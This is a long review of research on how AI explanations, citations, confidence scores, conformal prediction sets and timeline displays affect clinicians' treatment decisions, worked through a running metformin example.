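If the two results do differ, the task could be one reason. Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists had a written history as well as scans, and GPT-4's rationale could connect the two. The primary care physicians had only a photograph, so a rationale had less to connect. The skin task was also so hard for them that their accuracy started at 11.5%, and wrong advice could not lower it much. The small drop is therefore weak evidence for Xu and colleagues' conclusion that physicians resisted wrong advice.

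Expertise does not explain the pattern well. Xu and colleagues argue that expertise protects people from persuasive text. In a separate experiment, they asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma from harmless moles. Written rationales raised their accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when it was wrong, compared with 8.6 and 14.6 points for the prediction alone. Medical students also relied on the AI more than the primary care physicians did, and in the insulin study the less experienced clinicians gained the most. But the radiologists benefited from rationales even on cases that matched their subspecialty, which is hard to explain if rationales do little for experts.

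The type of rationale is a more promising explanation. In the radiology experiment, the same model produced the diagnosis and the reasoning in one answer. In the skin experiment, GPT-4V had to justify another model's prediction even when it was wrong, and its prompt may have encouraged a confident tone. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V justified that diagnosis by noting that the mole's two halves did not match. However, the skin experiment does not show that a rationale from the classifier itself would have worked better, because an image classifier cannot write one.

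The clinicians may also have differed in how well they could check the rationales. A radiologist can look for a mass that a rationale mentions. GPT-4V rarely invented signs, but it often cited ambiguous ones that were only partly visible, and a primary care physician may struggle to decide whether a border is "irregular". This remains a hypothesis because neither experiment varied how easy the rationale was to check.

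The results for wrong advice suggest that radiologists did not use the step-by-step explanation to catch errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, they followed the advice about as often with the step-by-step explanation (30.4%) as with the brief answer (30.6%). When the diagnosis was right, they followed it slightly more often if the step-by-step explanation contained an error (94.0%) than if it did not (90.8%). The step-by-step explanation helped doctors spot mistakes, as Spitzer and colleagues claim, only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses, where radiologists followed the wrong top choice at least 63% of the time.

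### Whether an explanation helps verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a general account of results like these. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only if it makes it easier to verify that the recommendation is correct. They count a decision as improved only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

Their main example is a maze. Suppose an AI reports that there is a way through. Without an explanation, a person can either trust the AI or solve the maze themselves. If the AI draws the path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Checking a path is much quicker than finding one, so the AI can help even if it is often wrong.

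Most explanations in medicine don't help a clinician check whether a recommendation is right. A feature attribution describes how the model reached its answer, but knowing that eGFR contributed 0.20 to a score doesn't tell a clinician whether metformin is the right choice. An explanation can sometimes expose an obvious fault, such as a lung cancer model relying on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom helps. The AI may be wrong for a plausible reason, so the explanation doesn't reveal the error. Or it may be right for a bad reason, in which case the person might reject a correct answer and at best has to solve the problem from scratch.

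On this account, an explanation's faithfulness to how the model reached its recommendation matters less than people assume, at least for a single decision. An argument the model never used could still help if the reader can check it. A faithful list of the model's numerical weights would be useless to a clinician at the bedside.

Fok and Weld support the argument with 29 tasks from earlier studies. The explanation enabled verification in five tasks, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three they also did so when the person saw just the AI's answer and confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations enabled verification, apparently already knowing the results. The five successes involved mazes, trivia and reading questions, not medicine. The one study of treatment,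 in which clinicians thought aloud about sepsis cases, was among the failures.

The later clinical results mostly fit Fok and Weld's argument. Clinicians with AI help did worse than the AI alone in the antidepressant, radiology and skin experiments, so none of those explanations met Fok and Weld's standard. The feature-based reasons for antidepressants and sepsis doses gave clinicians no way to check the advice, and did not noticeably help. The shuffled insulin explanations paired good advice with bad reasons, and some clinicians did worse with them.

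This account explains the benefits less well. Junior clinicians set better insulin doses with reasons than without help, even though they could not verify a dose from a list of contributing data. The reasons may have taught them something or made them more willing to follow a good model. An explanation can therefore be useful without enabling verification, but mainly when the AI is better than the person using it, because anything that increases trust then tends to raise average accuracy. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes the opposite situation, a diagnostic experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which advice from a systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

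Treatment plans are especially hard to verify. Fok and Weld point out that a drawing of the route to one exit is little help in deciding which of three exits is closest, because the person also needs the routes to the other two. Similarly, a good reason for metformin does not show that it is better than the alternatives, and even a full comparison leaves some uncertainty about how this patient will respond.

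### Citations that appear to support the answer

A citation seems to give clinicians a reason they can verify. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with CORA, a language model system that answers questions about skin disease and cites passages from guidelines and textbooks. 46 physicians each answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answers with their sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and decided whether to change their own answers. The questions covered both diagnosis and treatment.

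Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 correct answers with wrong ones. What they did depended heavily on whether they thought the citations supported CORA:

| Situation | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
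| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The bottom row gives reason to doubt that sources will expose errors. A passage can be about the right disease and drug without establishing the answer. When physicians took such a passage as support, they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Having sources may have made them less careful, because they believed they had checked the answer.

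The numbers in that row are small, and the study does not prove that the citations caused the switches. Physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so the answer may have persuaded some of them first and led them to read the passage more generously. No group saw the answer without citations. The researchers also asked participants not to consult other sources, though a careful doctor in a clinic might do so.

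Even with these limits, the result adds to Fok and Weld's account the condition that a reason has to let the reader tell a correct recommendation from a wrong one. A reason that only looks easy to check can make this harder. Chanda and colleagues suggest that displays should distinguish a source that proves the answer from one that only matches its topic.

For the metformin plan, "kidney function is adequate" with a link to the drug label would be a weak reason, because the label is relevant but contains no information about this patient. A better reason would be "the label allows starting metformin above an eGFR of 45, and her last result in this record was 52, eight months ago". A clinician could confirm the threshold, the result and the date within a minute, and might then order a new test.

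## Confidence scores, ranges and other signs of uncertainty

A clinician who finds the reasons for a plan sound may still want to know how likely the plan is to be right. A confidence score is meant to express that likelihood as a single number. How useful the score is depends on what it measures and on whether clinicians make better decisions when they see it.

### What one percentage can hide

Suppose the metformin plan is labeled "92% confident". The remaining 8% could come from at least four sources, each of which requires a different response.

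| Source of uncertainty | Metformin example | What might reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's facts | Her eGFR may have changed in eight months | A new blood test |
| The treatment's effect | Metformin may not lower her glucose enough | Trying it and measuring the result |
| The model's competence | The model may have learned from few patients like her | Testing it on similar patients |
| Disagreement among experts | Specialists might prefer different drugs for her | Possibly nothing |

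Researchers often use a simpler division. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance or ambiguity in the data and which more data cannot remove, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned. An out-of-date test result fits neither category well. The woman in the clinic has an eGFR of 28, but the model treats the old result of 52 as a fact. A score calculated from its output can therefore be high, and even correct for patients with an eGFR of 52, without applying to her.

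Disagreement among experts limits what any confidence score can mean. *Toward uncertainty-aware manual delineation of brain tumours using eye-tracking and image-derived features* notes that doctors' outlines of the same brain tumour can vary substantially, particularly when the tumour has no clear edge. In its preliminary survey, 18 medical professionals rated the usefulness of marking where an outline is uncertain at a median of 8 out of 10. Similarly, if specialists would split six to four between two drugs, a score of 60% for the more popular one may fairly describe their opinions, but a clinician could easily misread it as a sign that the model is performing poorly.

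### How software produces a score

A model that chooses from a fixed list gives each option a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of option *k* = exp(score of *k*) / sum of exp(score) over all options.

Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the model has to divide them among the options even when every option is unsuitable. Language models use the same formula to choose the next word, or part of a word, so a developer can also turn word probabilities into a confidence score. But a word can have a low probability just because there are several ways to phrase the same fact. The title of a 2025 paper by Gao, Myers and colleagues, *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, includes the warning that "next-word probability is not pre-test probability". Pre-test probability is a doctor's estimate of how likely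 a disease is before testing for it.

Another method is to ask a language model the same question several times, with some randomness, and measure how often the answers agree. If eight of ten answers recommend metformin and two recommend another drug, the agreement is 80%. A related measure, entropy, takes account of the whole spread of answers:

entropy = − sum of (share of answers × log of that share).

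With natural logarithms, entropy is 0 when all ten answers agree, 0.50 for an eight-to-two split and 0.69 for an even split. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) compared several methods on ten open models and found that entropy gave the best results overall, though it multiplies the computation needed. Entropy cannot reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. Ten answers that all rely on the eGFR of 52 would probably all recommend metformin.

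The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, had models answer a question, then sent back the question and answer and asked for a certainty rating from 0 to 100. The result is easy to read, and the method doesn't require access to the model's internal probabilities. However, the rating is itself generated text, and different models may use the scale differently.

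Testoni and Calixto also tried reading signs of doubt from the reasoning that some models write before they answer. They counted the words in the reasoning, the questions in it and the uses of "Wait", then fitted a formula that predicts correctness from the three counts. The method needed only one answer per question. It was better calibrated than entropy on both models tested but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its calibration was better partly because they fitted the formula on 40% of the same question set.

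A confidence score can also come from clinicians' earlier decisions. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) describes software that uses cancer patients' drug histories to classify whether each change of drugs begins a new line of treatment. The software groups similar changes, and the confidence score depends on how consistently clinicians have ruled on that group. Clinicians then review the patients with the least supported classifications. This software labels past treatment, but a hospital could score proposed plans the same way if it had enough clinician rulings on similar plans.

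### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of how well scores match reality is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort cases into groups by stated confidence, often ten groups of equal width, and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of cases that were right:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of all cases in the group) × |share right − average confidence|.

Here is a made-up example with 100 treatment plans, in which the other confidence groups are empty:

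| Stated confidence | Plans | Average confidence | Plans that were right | Gap | Share of plans × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70% | 20 | 65% | 11 (55%) | 10 points | 2.0 |
| 80–90% | 30 | 85% | 21 (70%) | 15 points | 4.5 |
| 90–100% | 50 | 95% | 45 (90%) | 5 points | 2.5 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 2.0 + 4.5 + 2.5 = 9 percentage points, or 0.09. The system is overconfident in every group, most of all in the 80% to 90% group.

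A low ECE does not make a score useful. In the example, 77 of the 100 plans were right. A system that gave every plan a confidence of 77% would have an ECE of zero, but the clinician could not tell which 23 plans were wrong. To show this, the score must also discriminate, meaning that right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. Researchers usually measure discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

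*Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with TypeSafe AI's Jev, a model that writes no text and only assigns probabilities to a fixed list of options. On 1,373 medical exam questions, Jev was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.063 against 0.146 for GPT-6 Sol. Yet this did not let a clinician accept more answers at the same accuracy, because both models were right about 94% of the time on the roughly half of answers they were most confident about.

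Poor calibration is often easy to correct. Temperature scaling divides all of a model's raw scores by one number before converting them to probabilities, which makes an overconfident model's probabilities less extreme. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) found that this removed most of the calibration error in two strongly overconfident open models. The method doesn't change which option a model ranks highest, so it lowers the confidence shown for a wrong treatment choice but doesn't correct the choice.

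### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single score with a set of options. Suppose a developer has 99 past cases in which specialists agreed on the right drug, and wants the sets to include the right drug at least 90% of the time.

1. For each past case, the software records the probability that the model gave to the right drug.
2. It sorts these 99 probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 90th as a cut-off, because 0.90 × (99 + 1) = 90.
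3. For a new patient, it displays every drug whose probability is at or above the cut-off.

If a display lists only drugs that score above a cut-off of 0.15, and the model gives metformin 0.60 and three other drugs 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, the clinician sees metformin and the drug with 0.25. A long list is a sign that the model is uncertain.

The guarantee comes from a simple argument about ranks. If the new patient resembles the past ones, the probability of her right drug is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being in the top 90, which puts the drug in the set. The argument does not require the model to be accurate or well calibrated. It can still fail in several ways:

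- The new patients differ from the past ones, for example because a kidney ward uses software that its developer calibrated in a general diabetes clinic.
- The developer updates the model, or a new guideline changes which drug counts as right, and nobody recalculates the cut-off.
- Specialists labelled the past cases wrongly, in which case the set will reliably contain what they would have chosen, mistakes included.
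- The right treatment is missing from the list of options, so no cut-off can include it.

Even when the guarantee holds, it holds only on average across patients. If one patient in seven has failing kidneys, the sets could include the right drug for 60% of those patients and 95% of everyone else and still average 90%. The woman in the metformin example would be in the group with the 60% rate, but the display would still show 90%.

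In practice, the results depend on the model and the version of the method. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* reports that the guarantee held in every setting, but that the sets were informative only when the model was accurate. An inaccurate model can meet the target by listing nearly every option. Testoni and Calixto, who built their sets from 20 sampled answers per question, also aimed for 90%:

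| Model | Right answer in the set, all questions | Treatment questions only | Average options per set, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 93.8% | 92.2% | 1.18 |
| Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B | 90.1% | 91.1% | 1.40 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.5% | 86.8% | 1.08 |

Llama-3.1-70B missed the target in every specialty and for every type of question, although its entropy scores had looked good. Its sets rarely contained more than one option. Sampling may be part of the problem, because when a model repeats the same wrong answer 20 times, the software has little basis for adding another option.

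### One score for a whole plan

These methods all suit a question with one answer. A treatment plan contains many decisions, and confidence in the whole plan falls quickly as their number grows. If a plan has ten independent items and each is 95% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60% (0.95^10).

| Items in the plan | All right, if each is 95% likely | All right, if each is 99% likely |
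|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |

If errors in different items are independent, each item in a ten-item plan must be about 99.5% likely to be right for the whole plan to have a 95% chance of being free of errors. If each item were only 95% likely to be right, a display that averaged the items would show 95%, but the plan would have about a 40% chance of containing a mistake.

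The items in a treatment plan are rarely independent. If each of ten items has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that the whole plan is right could be as low as 50%, if the errors never occur together, or as high as 95%, if they always do. Errors may occur together when all the items rely on the same kidney result, for example. The ten scores alone are not enough to work out where in that range the plan falls.

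The items in a plan also differ in importance, but an error in the date of a routine eye test would lower a combined score as much as an error in the choice of drug. The calculation also covers only what is in the plan, and the main weakness of g-AMIE's plans was what they left out. Scoring each item separately at least shows the clinician which one is weakest, but finding omissions requires a different check.

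### How well language models judge themselves

Boie and colleagues asked six models 2,000 multiple-choice exam questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho tested a newer model on three sets of questions.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Exam questions, 20 specialties | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | Exam questions, 20 specialties | 91.1% | 0.063 |
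| Gemini 2.5 | Exam questions, 20 specialties | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | Exam questions, 20 specialties | 85.7% | 0.127 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Exam questions, some unanswerable | 82.7% | 0.146 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Questions about research abstracts | 78.2% | 0.141 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Difficult diagnostic cases | 82.4% | 0.084 |

The tests differ too much to conclude that GPT-6 Sol is less well calibrated than the older models. Among the models given the same test, the more accurate ones were not always better calibrated. Gemini 2.5 ranked second for accuracy but fifth of six for calibration.

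GPT-6 Sol reported at least 90% confidence in 93.2% of its answers to the exam questions, and 180 of its 237 errors were among them. About 13% of all its answers were wrong despite this high confidence. When its confidence was between 80% and 90%, it was right only 41.1% of the time.

Most of these errors, about 148 or more than 60% of the total, came from questions with no answer. The correct response to these 162 questions was "I don't know or cannot answer", and GPT-6 Sol chose it for only 8.6% of them. Some of the questions were artificial, such as those about a fictional organ, so the overall ECE probably exaggerates how overconfident the model would be on ordinary questions. But when a treatment plan is based on an incomplete record, the information also does not support an answer, and the model's confidence was least reliable in that situation.

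Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the correct answer in exam questions with "insufficient information". Models varied widely in how often they chose it, and some kept picking wrong answers with high confidence. On unaltered questions, GPT-5 was slightly underconfident, while GPT-4o was overconfident.

A model's average calibration can hide large errors on particular kinds of cases. In the study by Boie and colleagues, the mean ECE ranged from 0.041 for skin disease to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Some of that difference may be chance, since each specialty had only 100 questions, and the researchers did not control for difficulty. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) tested a model that was slightly too cautious overall. When a patient's information pointed to both Alzheimer's disease and depression, the model's accuracy fell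 to 44.4% while its average confidence stayed at 72.8%. This result comes from only nine trials, but conflicting information is common in real records. Testoni and Calixto (2026) report in *Calibrated?* that mentioning a patient's sexual orientation or religion, even when irrelevant, also distorted models' accuracy and confidence.

Confidence scores based on agreement across repeated answers can also be too high. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* used this method to measure the confidence of models including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on problems where the usual approach fails, and found that they had low accuracy and were overconfident.

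There is less evidence on treatment. In tests of older models, nearly every type of score was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on treatment questions than on diagnosis questions. In *Mind the Gap*, the two reasoning models were also less accurate on treatment. DeepSeek-R1-70B, for example, answered 80.6% of treatment questions correctly, compared with 83.9% of diagnosis questions. These were exam questions with one right option, which are much easier to be confident about than a full treatment plan.

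Real patient records may be harder still. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* tested whether models could recognise when a record left the diagnosis uncertain. The best off-the-shelf model did so in 5.7% of cases, and in 65.8% after further training on the task. Models can therefore learn to recognise this uncertainty, but a hospital should not assume that a general-purpose model will.

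### Percentages beside a recommendation

The evidence on how clinicians respond to percentages comes mainly from diagnosis. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 US clinicians, about 60% of them radiologists, to judge whether breast ultrasound images showed healthy tissue, a benign tumour or a malignant one. The AI system was right 81% of the time. Participants went through five stages of ten images each, always in the same order:

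1. No AI help
2. The AI's suggestion alone
3. The suggestion with a percentage for each of the three diagnoses
4. The percentages and the suspected location of the tumour
5. The same, with high- and low-confidence areas marked on the image

The researchers counted a top percentage of 90% or more as high confidence. When it was below 90%, clinicians' trust was 0.16 points lower and their agreement with the AI was 0.19 points lower, on five-point scales, than when images had no percentage. Clinicians also took longer. High percentages did not significantly change trust, agreement or time, although the researchers wrote in the abstract that high percentages substantially increased trust.

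Rezaeian and colleagues also conclude that high percentages led to over-reliance and lowered accuracy, but the figures behind this look wrong. Accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points with high scores (p = 0.020) and by 8.7 points with low scores (p = 0.675), and it would be strange for the much smaller drop to be the significant one. The two p-values may have been swapped, since swapping them would make the estimates for high and low scores about equally precise, as they are for the other three outcomes. If so, the significant drop was on images with low scores, which may have been harder to diagnose. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that high percentages cause over-reliance.

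The clinicians rated their mental demand and stress after each stage with AI help, using two questions from NASA-TLX. None of the added information significantly changed mental demand. Compared with the suggestion alone, showing percentages and the tumour's location raised stress by 0.39 points on a five-point scale. Showing percentages alone raised it by 0.21 points, which could be chance. All of these comparisons are uncertain because the stages came in a fixed order, so practice and fatigue could have affected the later ones. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) describes the same design and concludes that adding information did not always improve trust or diagnosis.

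The format of a confidence score may also matter. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a skin cancer screening experiment in which frequencies (such as "9 out of 10 cases like this") helped people adjust how much they relied on the AI.

### Marks on answers, steps and words

A long answer can contain both reliable and doubtful statements, so a display could mark each one separately. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 members of the public, all with degrees and none in medical jobs. Each person answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a language model that was right on four. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. The others saw a bar with one percentage for the whole answer, a diagram with a percentage for each step of the argument, or red shading on individual words.

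| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Each step | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. Shading the words increased agreement with the AI, perhaps because most words had little or no shading, which made the text look reliable. The displays for whole answers and steps made people less sure of their own answers without changing how often they followed the AI.

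The diagram of steps also reduced checking. People who saw it clicked on a source link for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group that saw no sign of uncertainty, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer without looking elsewhere, but their judgments were no better. Less checking would be a problem for a treatment plan, because the eGFR of 28 is in another laboratory's records and the diagram would not show it.

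The percentages for answers and steps came from the model's own ratings, but the shading came from word probabilities, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of finer marks from the effect of different scores. Clinicians might also use the marks better than lay people who have no other way to assess the answer.

A system can also express uncertainty in words. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is uncertainty, but..." did. A phrase like this may be easier to notice than a percentage, but it does not show which part of the answer is in doubt.

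### Ranges

The natural way to show uncertainty about a dose is a range, such as "8 units of insulin (6 to 10)". A display can also rank several doses by their expected value, as some sepsis software does. A range is more compact but ambiguous, because a clinician might take "6 to 10" to mean that any dose in the range is safe, that most specialists would choose a dose within it, or that the model predicts the best dose is within it.

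Rollwagen and colleagues found that hospital staff can misread ranges even when the screen explains them. They tested scheduling software, not treatment software, with 12 ward managers and four nurses at one hospital. The software forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent. Participants used three versions: one showed a single forecast line, the second added a shaded band for the 95% range, and the third also included a record of how accurate past forecasts had been.

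Participants were good at finding the days that needed more or fewer staff, averaging at least 0.94 out of 1 on every version, but they averaged between 0.28 and 0.50 when asked which days had the most or least uncertain forecasts. Many looked for the highest or lowest point of the band instead of comparing its width. A note explaining how to read the band did not solve the problem. On a dosing chart, the same mistake would lead a clinician to treat the highest dose as the least certain.

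The band also lowered participants' confidence in their decisions, from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale. When the record of past forecasts was added, confidence was 4.44, which was not significantly different from either score. Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty alone may be counterproductive. Lower confidence is not necessarily harmful, because a planner should be less sure when a forecast is shaky. But the band lowered confidence without improving the planners' answers to the basic questions about the forecast. The study was small, and the researchers drew the bands by hand to suit the tasks.

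A more basic complaint was that people did not know how to respond. One participant asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Another suggested scheduling spare staff on days when absences were hard to predict. Rollwagen and colleagues recommend putting that kind of advice in the display. For the metformin plan, "kidney function uncertain: last test eight months ago, repeat before the first dose" would be more useful than "78% confident", because it identifies the doubtful fact and the test that would settle it.

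### Uncertainty maps in radiotherapy planning

Colour can show how serious a warning is, as in alerts that clinics in Kenya have used. It can also show where on an image the software is unsure. This second use suits radiotherapy planning, because someone has to outline the tumour and nearby organs on a scan before the software can plan the dose, and an error in the outline can send radiation to the wrong place.

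In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation*, Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025) studied four experienced oncologists at a Swedish hospital. Ten versions of a model, each trained on a different part of the data, outlined the prostate and rectum of 35 patients. The software measured how much the ten results differed at each point and coloured the scan from blue (agreement) to red (disagreement). The oncologists first corrected the outlines without this map and, at least four weeks later, corrected the same original outlines with it.

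Three of the oncologists worked faster with the map, saving 0.7 to 2 minutes per patient, or about 14% to 33%. The fourth only estimated the times. In the least uncertain areas of the prostate scans, the oncologists changed 50% fewer points than before. There was no clear pattern for the rectum.

The map mainly led the oncologists to leave the certain areas alone, although Rogowski and colleagues had expected it to draw attention to the uncertain ones. The oncologists did not always notice this influence. According to the researchers, the one who found the map unhelpful was the most affected by it, and became less confident about both organs. As a group, the oncologists were slightly less confident in their final prostate outlines with the map, even though they made fewer changes.

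The time saved is encouraging, but some of it may have come from practice, because every oncologist saw the map second. The original outlines were also very good, so leaving them alone was usually reasonable. The researchers did not plant any errors in the blue areas, so the study cannot show whether the oncologists would have missed one. The oncologists' comments included a concern that less experienced colleagues might hesitate to make corrections outside the coloured areas.

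Such errors are possible because the ten models can all agree and still be wrong. They all learned from outlines drawn at the same hospital. If those outlines had a consistent fault, or if another hospital followed different rules, the models could agree on a wrong edge and the map would colour it blue. Rogowski and colleagues therefore warn that the benefit depends on the training data matching local practice. A hospital that adopts such a map would need to check the blue areas in particular, because its oncologists are likely to stop looking there.

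## Timelines and comparisons of treatment options

A confidence score describes a recommendation at one moment, but a treatment plan can run for months. A timeline plots past events and planned actions over time so that a clinician can check their order and spacing. A comparison of options helps the clinician judge whether another treatment would suit the patient better.

### What a timeline has to show

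A timeline for checking a plan needs to include:

- earlier treatments and how the patient responded to them
- the patient's present state, with the date of each measurement
- the planned actions, with their doses and durations
- triggers, meaning events that should stop or change the plan
- review points, when someone will check whether the treatment is working

The metformin plan would look like this:

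```
                8 months ago         Today                   In 3 months
eGFR            52 . . . . . . . . . ? . . . . . . . . . . . no test planned
Blood glucose                        too high                test
Treatment       diet --------------> metformin, dose rising each week ---->
Triggers                             none listed
```

The top row shows that the only kidney result is eight months older than the decision that depends on it, and that the plan includes no new test even though the dose will rise. Like a list of assumptions, this gap prompts the clinician to look for a newer result, even if the record does not contain the eGFR of 28. The empty row of triggers is also useful because it shows that the plan omits the drug label's instruction to stop metformin if the eGFR falls below 30.

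A solid line across the gap from 52 to today would make the old result look current. Some prediction models fill gaps in their data the same way, by carrying the last value forward, so a display that plotted the model's inputs instead of the actual tests could hide the error.

### LifeLines, AsbruView and CareCruiser

Patient timelines are much older than AI-generated treatment plans. LifeLines began in 1994 as a display for juvenile justice records, and its developers started adapting it to medicine a year later, according to the University of Maryland's *LifeLines for Visualizing Patient Records*. *LifeLines* (Plaisant, Mushlin and colleagues, 1998) describes the medical version, which fits an overview of the record on one screen. Bars represent illnesses and drugs, dots mark single events, and users can zoom in for details.

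In *Viewing personal history records* (Alonso, Rose and colleagues, 1998), 36 people answered questions about a personal history using either the LifeLines timeline or a table. Those using LifeLines answered much faster, mainly when a question involved comparing intervals or connecting different categories of event, and they remembered more afterwards. Checking a treatment plan raises similar questions, such as whether a kidney test came before or after a change of drug. However, the experiment did not test whether people could find a mistake in a plan.

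Kosara and Miksch point out in *Metaphors of Movement* that a timeline bar needs a known start and end, which planned treatment often lacks. For example, restarting metformin after a contrast scan depends on a kidney test, so nobody can say in advance where the new bar should begin. The plan language Asbru deals with this by storing the earliest and latest times an action may start and finish, along with its shortest and longest duration.

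Kosara and Miksch built AsbruView to make such plans readable for physicians. One view shows the plan as a running track that the physician follows while treating the patient, with traffic signs for the conditions that pause or end the plan. The other view has a time scale and special symbols for uncertain starts and ends. Six physicians judged AsbruView usable and easy to understand, according to a thesis also called *Metaphors of Movement*. The evidence is stronger for PlanningLines, a related way to draw treatment plans with uncertain timing. In a comparison by Aigner, Miksch and colleagues, people who used PlanningLines made fewer mistakes and worked faster than people who used a traditional chart.

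CareCruiser added the patient's response to treatment. The program, which Gschwandtner, Aigner and colleagues (2011) present in *CareCruiser*, draws a plan as a grey bar with a diamond for each action, next to a graph of the patient's measurements. In their example, the plan aims to keep a newborn's blood oxygen between 90% and 92%. The program can colour the graph by its distance from the goal, by how steeply it rises or falls, or by progress since the treatment began:

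progress = (current value − starting value) / (intended value − starting value).

If the baby's oxygen starts at 80% and the goal is 90%, a reading of 85% counts as 50% progress and a reading of 78% as −20%. The colours make it easy to see what happened after each action, but they can't show that the action caused the change, because the baby might have improved anyway.

### How the AI Clinician ranks treatments

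LifeLines, AsbruView and CareCruiser display records or plans that people wrote. For *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) built a screen for software that recommends treatments. The software was a version of AI Clinician, the sepsis system that also featured in the dosing experiments by Nagendran, Festor and colleagues.

Every four hours, AI Clinician assigns the patient to one of 750 groups, called states, and chooses one of 25 actions, which combine five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressor. Sivaraman and colleagues trained their version on the hospital records of 18,143 patients with sepsis. The system receives a reward if the patient survives and a penalty if the patient dies, on a scale from −100 to 100.

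The software works out the value of each action from what tended to happen next in the records. In simplified form:

value of an action = sum over possible next states of (chance of reaching that state × value of the best action there).

If 90% of patients would survive after an action followed by the best possible care, the action's value would be about 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80. A dose's value can therefore include a benefit that appears only days later. The model treats states as memoryless, so two patients in the same state get the same recommendation, however they reached it.

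The system often gave several actions similar values instead of giving one a much higher value. A single recommendation would hide this, so the researchers also tested a ranked list.

### Four versions of the screen

The study involved 24 intensive care clinicians from one US hospital system: 15 attending (senior) physicians, three doctors in specialist training, and six advanced practice providers. Each treated four patients from real records while thinking aloud. The screen always included graphs of the patient's measurements and a record of earlier treatments, and each patient came with a different version of the AI's advice:

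| Version | What the clinician saw from the AI |
|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing |
| Recommendation only | The recommended doses of fluid and vasopressor, in a sentence |
| Reasons | The recommendation and the five measurements that did most to place the patient in their state |
| Alternatives | The recommendation and five possible actions ranked by value, coloured by how often past clinicians had chosen each |

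Clinicians chose one of three options for the fluid and for the vasopressor: start or increase, stop or decrease, or leave unchanged. They did not have to enter exact doses. The researchers deliberately picked cases in which AI Clinician disagreed with what most clinicians had done, and did not try to judge who was right.

Showing reasons raised the AI's rated usefulness by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale, compared with showing the recommendation alone. Showing alternatives did not raise it significantly. Neither display had much effect on what clinicians chose. They agreed fully with the AI about 42% of the time in each of the three versions that showed its advice, compared with 33% when they had not seen the advice, a difference of about two of the 24 decisions per version.

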